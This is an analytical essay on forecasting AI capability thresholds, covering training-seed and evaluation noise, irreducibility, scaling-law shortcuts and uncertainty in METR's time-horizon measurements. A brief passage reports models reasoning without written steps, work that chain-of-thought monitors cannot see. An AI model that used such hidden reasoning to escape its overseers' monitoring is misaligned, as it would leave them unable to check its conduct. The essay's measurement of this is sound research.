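Establishing a small improvement can take many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, if the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, a developer would need 16 seeds for each version of a model to establish a 5-point gain, and about 99 for a 2-point gain. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) find that a single run can give a rough idea of the seed noise. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between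 seeds also varied more between successive saved versions of a single run. A single run would probably miss a split like the one in the Qwen experiment, since it ends up in only one of the clusters.

It is unclear whether a capability threshold behaves more like an average or like a single task. Breaking into a network takes many skills, and strength in one might make up for weakness in another. But if one missing skill blocks the whole attack, a threshold could be as sensitive to the seed as the repetition task was. None of these experiments involved retraining a frontier model, so they can't settle the question.

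### When a seed counts as chance

A computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure, so training produces the same model every time if the seed and data are the same and the hardware rounds every number in the same way. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used this to study how sensitive training is to small changes. They removed all other randomness, made two copies of a network and changed as little as one weight in one copy. When they made the change early in training, the copies reliably ended up with different internal solutions but similar performance. The same change had much less effect later in training.

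The seed is therefore a source of aleatoric uncertainty only relative to a forecaster's model. A forecaster who knows the size, data and training method but not the seed has to treat the result as partly chance. If they also have the seed and the code, nothing is left to chance, but they may have to carry out the whole training run to learn the result. Watching the run may not reveal it much sooner. Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise their two bad runs from statistics about the weights, but could predict them reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

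Forecasters can repeat a training run to estimate the probability of success, but they still can't tell which run will succeed. If 16 of 80 runs gain an ability, the estimated probability is 20%, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but the outcome of the next run would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 20% chance.

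In the example of a model with either a 10% or a 90% chance of crossing a threshold, repeated runs would soon show which figure is right, leaving only aleatoric uncertainty. If those runs use smaller models, the forecaster must also know how the probability changes with scale.

Chance in training matters most at scales where some runs succeed and others fail. When nearly all runs have the same outcome, little uncertainty remains, since an event with a 1% probability has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty. In the Qwen experiment, tripling the model's size and giving it more passes through the data eliminated the failures at the 10% mixture. If frontier models behaved similarly, the period of mixed outcomes might last only about one model generation, but nobody has shown that they do.

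### Noise in the tests

Testing the same model twice can also give different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on 500 software-repair tasks, with two sets of supporting tools and two settings for randomness. They repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6 points.

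One of the settings was a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the word it gives the highest probability. This should have made the runs identical, but the scores varied about as much as before. One reason is that computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. When two words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

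Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect of rounding by running models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the hardware processes together). They tested one model with 7 billion parameters on a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers.

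Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation in online services to changes in batch size, which depends on the load on the server. The variation looks like chance to a user, but the operator can record the load or remove its effect. Removing the effect slowed one popular system by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

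Testers can average out the remaining noise by repeating the test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Tests of dangerous abilities are often too expensive to repeat that many times. For example, the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview had 10 attempts each at The Last Ones, and finished it 3 and 6 times. If both had a 45% chance on each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about 26% of the time, so these totals are weak evidence that the later version was better. A perfect record is harder to attribute to luck, since a model with a 78% chance per attempt would match GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs of Zero Energy only about one time in 20.

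Guessing adds a fairly predictable amount to the score on a long multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average of 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and would reach 40 in fewer than one in a thousand tests. It is therefore unlikely to lift a weak model's score above a high pass mark. Guessing helps even less on tasks without a short list of options, such as breaking into a network.

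### Is this noise irreducible?

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, sorted the noise in AI tests into aleatoric and epistemic kinds. They had a language model rate more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning each demands, and also on how hard the answer is to guess. They then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly.

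The predictions were good but imperfect. Zhou and colleagues class some of the error as epistemic, because they could reduce it by adding useful scales or extending the existing ones, whose top level is "5 or above". They describe the aleatoric part as "inherently irreducible". Its sources include lucky guesses, test questions that a model has memorised, randomness in the model's answers, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and mistakes by the systems that graded the answers and rated the questions.

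Most of these sources are reducible for someone with more access. The contents of the training data are settled before the test begins, so memorisation isn't chance. A developer can check for it by searching the data, and an outsider can avoid it by writing new questions. Testers choose the prompt, so they can try several, and they can ask for a written answer instead of offering four options. Zhou and colleagues expect grading and rating to improve as language models do, and they urge researchers to minimise several of the sources they call irreducible.

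Zhou and colleagues conclude that guessing and memorisation have a large effect, but their results are also evidence against treating that effect as pure chance. A predictor that used only three ratings (how unusual a question is, how much work it involves and how hard it is to guess) still did fairly well. If those ratings help to predict the effect, at least some of it is not noise.

How many of the listed errors a forecaster can remove depends on the acquisition class, meaning the information the forecaster can obtain. A forecaster who has only the ratings and one recorded answer per question can't remove most of them, but a developer who can rerun the model and inspect its training data can remove or average out nearly all of them. The main error left is the random draw in a single attempt, which matters if one success is enough to cause harm.

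### The first crossing among several runs

Network owners need to know when *any* model will be able to break into their systems, and that can be easier to forecast than the result of a particular training run. Suppose five developers each train a model at a scale where a run has a 20% chance of gaining the ability. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%.

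Each developer's chance is still 20%, and nobody can say in advance which will succeed. With ten runs, the chance of at least one success rises to 89%.

Real training runs are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce the ability, in which case each run succeeds 40% of the time, and a 50% chance that they can't. Each run still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds falls to 46%. If the runs all succeed or fail together, that chance is 20%.

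| Number of runs | Independent | Partly shared outcome | Fully shared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues shows how large this effect can be, although it involved repeated attempts by one model, not separate training runs. One of their models solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If all attempts had been independent with that same chance of success, the model would have solved 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 52.9%. It also solved 15.5% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with an expected 0.5%. The attempts were correlated because each task's difficulty stayed about the same from one attempt to the next.

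If five runs share an unknown chance of crossing a threshold, equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the probability that at least one crosses is 70%. It would be 97% if each run's chance were drawn independently. Learning the shared chance would move the forecast to 41% or nearly 100%, so much of the uncertainty about whether any run crosses is epistemic.

The date of the first success also varies less when there are more independent runs. Suppose one developer completes a run every three months, each with a 20% chance of success. The average wait is 15 months, and there is about a one in ten chance of still waiting after 30 months. If five developers do the same, the chance of still waiting falls to about one in ten after six months, and the standard deviation of the wait drops from about 13 months to less than three.

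This calculation keeps the chance at 20%. In practice, it would probably rise as developers used more computing power, which would shorten both waits. A shared obstacle would lengthen them. If current methods can't produce the ability, more runs with the same methods won't help, and the date depends on when someone finds a better method.

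## Are some capabilities knowable only by training the model?

Some outcomes are hard to forecast even though chance plays no part in them. If training is computationally irreducible, even a forecaster with the code, data and random seed would need about as much computation as the training run to learn what the model can do.

Training a model appears to be the only way to answer some questions about it, but not all. Developers can use training runs with hundreds of times less computing power to forecast how well a model will predict text. Scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast, although new methods published in 2026 have made some of those forecasts much better.

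### Wolfram's simple programs

The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s and made it central to his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. One of his simplest examples, Rule 30, works on a row of black and white squares. Each step produces a new row, in which the colour of each square depends on the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. The new square is black if the left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two is black, but not if both conditions hold.

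Starting from a single black square, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are:

```
Step 0          1
Step 1        1 1 1
Step 2      1 1 0 0 1
Step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
Step 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random after that. Wolfram held that nobody can find its millionth entry without doing about as much work as the program does in a million steps. He based this on experiments with many such programs, not on a proof.

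Other questions about Rule 30 are easy. The outermost squares are black in every row, so we can tell without running the program that the pattern is exactly 2n + 1 squares wide after n steps. The middle column also seems to be black about half the time. A process is therefore irreducible only with respect to a particular question, so someone who calls AI training irreducible has to specify which fact about the finished model they mean.

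### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no single method can analyse every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has a given behaviour, such as printing the word "yes" at some point. The theorem applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program will print "yes", they could take any program, block its output, and add an instruction to print "yes" when it stops. The new program would print "yes" if and only if the original stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

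### Yampolskiy's argument

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions themselves and would therefore be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility as closely related limits, and concludes that AI can never be completely safe.

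Rice's theorem gives this argument little support. It rules out a method that works for all programs, while a tester needs one that works for a single model. A trained model is also finite, and the tester can limit the length of its answers, so every test ends. In principle, the tester could try every possible prompt up to some length. In practice, this would take far too much computation, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 fragments. Testers therefore have to rely on samples, which may miss an ability but can also confirm one, since a single successful intrusion shows that a model is able to break in.

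Yampolskiy's proof assumes that predicting a decision requires the intelligence to make it. But someone who is bad at arithmetic can predict what a calculator will display by using a second calculator. Similarly, a developer could run a copy of a model in a sealed environment and see what it does, without being as smart as the model. A defender of the proof might answer that running a copy doesn't count as predicting. That is a fair point, but the argument is then about irreducibility, that is, about whether the system's behavior can be predicted with less computation than running it takes.

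A bigger problem with applying the argument to capability thresholds is that a forecaster can predict an ability without predicting specific actions. Yampolskiy notes that Deep Blue's developers did not know which moves the chess computer would make, only that it would try to win. Yet a weak player facing Deep Blue could confidently predict that they would lose. Similarly, a forecaster can expect a model to get through AISI's Zero Energy network without knowing which flaw it will exploit.

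Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says statistical predictions can still be better than random, and he quotes Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible physical processes are predictable at a coarser level of description. Israeli and Goldenfeld built simplified versions of programs like Wolfram's that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without the small details. This does not work for every such program, and there is no known general rule for when it will.

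His argument is more relevant to defenders who want to know how an attack will happen. A reliable forecast that a model will be able to break into hardened networks may not help their owners decide which flaw to fix first.

### Chaos and the weather

Chaos limits forecasts in a different way, by making small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. A forecaster can have the right equations and plenty of computing power and still fail. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation using numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The simulated weather soon looked nothing like the original run. He later estimated that nobody could forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead.

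In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) put the current practical limit of weather forecasting at about 10 days. Beyond that, simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate.

Better measurements help surprisingly little. If an error starts at size e and doubles every T days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after

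T × log₂(E / e) days.

If a forecast's error doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by about 20. Heninger and Johnson argue that this limits any forecaster, however intelligent, because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects large objects.

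Critics reply that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from planning, it would also prevent humans from planning, and humans plan quite well. People can also control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although the pendulum's free motion is chaotic. These are good objections to the claim that chaos will stop AI from becoming much more capable than people, but they don't refute the narrower claim that some quantities are impossible to forecast far ahead, which is closer to what Heninger and Johnson defend.

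The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. For example, it is easy to estimate the average rainfall for next July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day that month. Neural networks seem to behave similarly, since changing one weight early in training can lead to a different internal solution with about the same overall performance.

But Heninger and Johnson describe an exception that may matter for thresholds. Some chaotic systems are multistable, meaning they can settle into one of several patterns with different statistics, depending on how they start. The small models that either learned a task or failed completely, depending on their seed, look like an example. If a dangerous ability behaved that way in a large model, a forecaster could estimate the odds of each pattern but might not be able to predict which one a given run would settle into.

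### The shortcut for training loss

Neither irreducibility nor chaos prevents developers from forecasting one important property of a language model. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss follows a scaling law, a formula that relates it to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

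loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text. Researchers estimate the other five values from small training runs. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because some text is unpredictable.

Delphi, a family of open models from the Marin project, provided a strict test of forecasting because the researchers registered their prediction before the training run. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, they predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computing power than the run. So a model's final loss can be predicted without training that model.

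Poor experiments can also hide a scaling law that exists. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones. The quality of the law depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 combinations, but it was clear though imprecise with 64 and accurate with 256. A researcher who stopped at 4 might have called the loss unpredictable, when more small runs would have revealed the law. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when a law is extended to much larger models.

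In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress, and he includes OpenAI's own figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. A forecaster in GPT-3.5's time might have predicted when the loss would reach 0.76, but would have needed other evidence to know that models would start to produce new mathematics at that level.

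Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. The Rupture Brief uses Kaplan's figures to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed this difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also cites recent studies in which later training made models with similar computing budgets differ widely.

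### Why task scores are harder to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) offers an explanation for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families on twelve well-known benchmarks. They measured how closely each question's score followed training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a final score.

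Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely a model's score on each question of a science benchmark correlated with its training compute. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options on the test, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

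Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, while a tempting wrong answer goes from 1% to 5%. (The rest of the probability is on text that isn't one of the options.) The model has become better at predicting the correct answer, but its answer is now marked wrong. To forecast the mark, a researcher has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this might be possible, which would make the forecasting error epistemic.

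*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

Small differences between experiments could also change the result for the same task. One group's models followed an irregular pattern on a test of common sense, while another's followed a clean scaling law, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but the trend appeared when the range was wider.

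These results are a good reason not to trust a task scaling law that nobody has checked. But the 61% figure comes from one collection of tasks and one simple type of curve, so it doesn't show that 61% of abilities are unforecastable. Lourie, Hu and Cho suggest that better techniques might overcome many of the difficulties.

Apple researchers soon reported much better forecasts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Instead of predicting the loss and then converting it into a score, they predicted the score Q directly from the computing power C:

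−log Q = A / C^α.

For example, if α is 0.2 and a model scores 30%, ten times as much computing power would raise that to about 47%. When Krajewski and colleagues extended their curves to models with up to 6.7 times more computing power, the average error was about 2 percentage points and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

However, they fitted the curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above random guessing, and they kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed. Their method works well once an ability has begun to appear, but safety forecasters often need a warning before then.

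### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

If every existing model scores zero on a task, a curve fitted to the scores gives almost no information about when the ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned weak models, giving them extra training on the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than before, and more training examples made it appear in weaker models still. By measuring how this point shifted with the number of examples, they could estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

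They tested this on four standard benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted their formula to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had made little or no progress on the tasks, then checked the forecast on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, their prediction of the loss at which the ability would appear was within 0.1 nats of the actual value.

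The method could not predict very far ahead. On four benchmarks, Snell and colleagues could predict an ability from models with 4.3, 3.9, 2.3 and 1.9 times less computing power. They also studied a hard programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this forecast.

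Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for tasks that require a model to combine many skills, so it may be a poor guide to network intrusion capabilities. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a new ability or brings out one the model already had.

Several methods from 2026 avoid extra training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted each step of expert solutions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step when given the earlier ones. Ranking 18 models by these measurements gave an average correlation of 0.81 with their ranking on hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The paper also used the measurements early in training to forecast later scores, and over an 18-fold increase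 in computing power, the error was about half that of existing methods.

Another approach is to let a neural network learn the shape of the curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained on past results from open models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models partial help with each problem, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of its words hidden. Small models that scored near zero without help solved some of the problems with it, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help.

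More help had much the same effect as more computing power, which made a forecast possible. Suppose seeing half of the solution raises a model's score as much as training with 100 times the computing power. A small model's score with that hint then indicates what a model trained with 100 times the computing power would score without it. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a single curve to both variables and set the amount of help to zero.

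They tried this on the Delphi models. The largest solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems, while the models used for the forecast had at most a thousandth of its computing power and solved at most about 2% without hints. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Adding models with a tenth of the largest model's computing power still left it 12 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

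To help the small model, the Delphi forecast mixed its word choices with those of a stronger model that was given the solution. The forecast also relied on several training runs at most model sizes. With only one run per size, the average error across a range of such forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

The main comparison leaves out cases in which no model in the family ever succeeded, so it doesn't show how often the method would predict an ability that then fails to appear. This gap matters for safety because people will soon ignore a forecaster who raises too many false alarms. The method also needs a correct solution to each problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested it only on questions that a model answers in one go.

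They suggest extending it to longer tasks by replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. For a cyber range, this would mean starting the model partway through an attack. AISI did something similar by accident when a setup error gave the Astra models a foothold in Zero Energy. If AISI also tests weaker models from both starting points, it could measure how much the foothold helps and perhaps use that to forecast when a model will succeed without one.

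Before this work, a forecaster with only the small Delphi models might reasonably have concluded that the larger model's score was knowable only by training it. The failure of existing methods is therefore weak evidence that training is the only way to find out, just as the failure to predict life outcomes was weak evidence that they are irreducibly random.

### How much notice a shortcut gives

When researchers can forecast a capability from models trained with less computing power, the difference in computing power can be converted into lead time. The table is based on the assumptions that the computing power in a developer's largest training run grows fourfold each year, and that researchers make the forecast as soon as the largest available models are large enough for it.

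| Method | What it predicts | Increase in computing power | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law for loss | Loss | 300 times | 4.1 years |
| Direct curve for scores | Score, once above chance | Up to 6.7 times | Up to 1.4 years |
| Fine-tuning small models | Loss at which an ability appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times | 6 to 13 months |
| Hints | Score, from near zero | 1,000 times | 5 years |

The longer periods are too optimistic for a real developer, because the models in these experiments had much the same design and training data, whereas developers change both from one generation to the next. A new method of reinforcement learning could make an ability appear years earlier without changing the loss. Forecasters would then have to repeat the small experiments with the new method once it exists.

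### What irreducibility costs

If a capability can't be predicted without training the model, forecasters learn whether the model has it only when training ends, too late to give any advance warning. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Astra. A forecaster who thought the chance was equally likely to be 10% or 90% would have to stay at 50% until training ended, but the developer can still test the finished model before anyone outside the company has access.

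Such a test helps the developer more than network owners, and it can't prevent earlier harm, for instance if someone steals the model during the last weeks of training. Tests on partly trained versions might give some warning, unless the ability appears at the very end.

Lost lead time matters most for the first model to cross a threshold. After Astra, people knew that a language model could defeat a hardened network, and the owners of such networks could start preparing for other developers to catch up. These owners now mainly need to forecast when an open-weight model will be able to do the same. They can base that forecast on how long earlier abilities took to spread, without predicting the result of any single training run.

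## How much of the error comes from things nobody has measured?

The researchers who forecast the Delphi models' scores knew how much computing power had gone into each model and could test each one as often as they liked. People who forecast the abilities of commercial models lack an accurate measure of what existing models can do, details of the next model (such as its computing power and training data), and a reliable link between test scores and the abilities that thresholds describe.

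All three gaps are epistemic, because someone could find out the missing facts. They can also be large. In January 2026, one forecaster published a range for what the best model could do at the end of the year. A few weeks later, the range of uncertainty about what the best model could already do was slightly wider than the forecaster's range.

### A forecast and a measurement compared

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons. It gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, with six attempts at each, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks so that it can time them. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

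On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at about five hours. Cotra (2026) describes how she made the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. Recent progress looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

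Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. In early March, METR corrected its estimate of the model's time horizon to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was already far above Cotra's 80th percentile for December.

Time horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to measure both uncertainties in doublings. In a normal distribution, the 20th and 80th percentiles are 1.68 standard deviations apart, and the ends of a 95% interval are 3.92 apart. The standard deviations are therefore roughly

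forecast for December: log₂(40 / 15) / 1.68 = 0.84 doublings

measurement of Opus 4.6: log₂(66 / 5.3) / 3.92 = 0.93 doublings.

METR's estimate for a model it had just tested was therefore more uncertain than Cotra's forecast for the best model at the end of the year. If her range covered only uncertainty about the pace of progress, adding an independent measurement error of 0.93 doublings would raise its standard deviation from 0.84 to √(0.84² + 0.93²) = 1.25 doublings. Her range of 15 to 40 hours would become about 12 to 50 hours.

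The comparison is rough because Cotra started from Opus 4.5, whose shorter horizon may have been easier to measure, and because the interval for Opus 4.6 is skewed. It extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. METR had fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 could manage five-hour tasks, but little evidence about whether it could manage 50-hour ones.

Cotra took the results to mean that her forecast had been too low. METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, she guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

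Uncertainty about models' current time horizons also makes forecast dates uncertain. If time horizons double every four months, the 3.6 doublings between the ends of METR's interval equal more than 14 months of progress. Even a forecaster who knew the pace exactly would therefore have had a range of over a year for when models would reach 200 hours.

### Why the best models are the hardest to measure

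METR's interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated the test, meaning that it could do almost everything in it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple formula for test scores that shows why this is a problem:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between C and D. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. It is steepest at 50% and almost flat near the ends.

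The slope of the curve relating score to capability is proportional to p(1 − p) at a score of p, which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. The same small improvement in capability moves the score about 13 times less at 98% than at 50%. Random error in the score also shrinks near 0% and 100%, but more slowly, so a tester needs about 13 times as many questions to measure capability equally precisely for a model that scores 98% as for one that scores 50%.

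The curve is just as flat near zero. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect models to pass the hardest tests later than they will.

METR's tests soon had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind its original time-horizon calculation took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, there were relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached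 "at least" 16 hours. A forecaster who enters that result in a trend as exactly 16 hours will probably underestimate how fast horizons are growing.

Another test, which measured what models can work out without writing down their reasoning, had the same problem. People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning can't see this work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the test, so its time horizon could be estimated only roughly, at between 8 minutes and an hour. The researchers' earlier median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

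Some of the error comes from the analysis. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 in March after correcting a statistical mistake. METR also treats the human time for each task as exact, although some tasks had only a few successful human attempts and others had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

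The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for long forecasts, because an error in the doubling time moves a predicted date more the further away that date is. By contrast, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move any predicted date by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too. Only METR has the data to check.

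On November 20, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that horizon matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. But METR had changed the test since January, so a 40-hour horizon in November may not mean the same as one in January.

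### Joining an old test to a new one

To follow progress for more than a year or two, forecasters have to link results from old tests to results from the harder tests that replace them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public evidence available for making these links up to August 12, 2026. Costa worked alone and selected the 62 AI systems in the audit, so its percentages may not hold for AI systems in general.

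METR had measured seven of these systems with both the original time-horizon test and the expanded version from January. Costa plotted the new results against the old ones on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, each doubling on the old test corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase (2^1.206) on the new one, so ten doublings become about twelve. A forecaster who added the new figures to the end of the old series could therefore mistake the change of test for faster progress.

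Seven systems are too few to measure this effect well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the revision may have stretched the scale by 2% to 39%. Costa estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a 10% stretch would require testing about 31 systems with both versions. The calculation also ignores errors in the old measurements, which on their own would tend to make the slope look too small.

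The answer can depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version. In raw percentages, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31, so the gaps between models seemed about a third wider on MMLU-Pro. On a scale that accounts for scores bunching near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98, so the gaps were almost unchanged.

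Even a single unchanged test may not measure progress evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that passes through the 2-to-30-minute range will make progress in that range look faster than it was.

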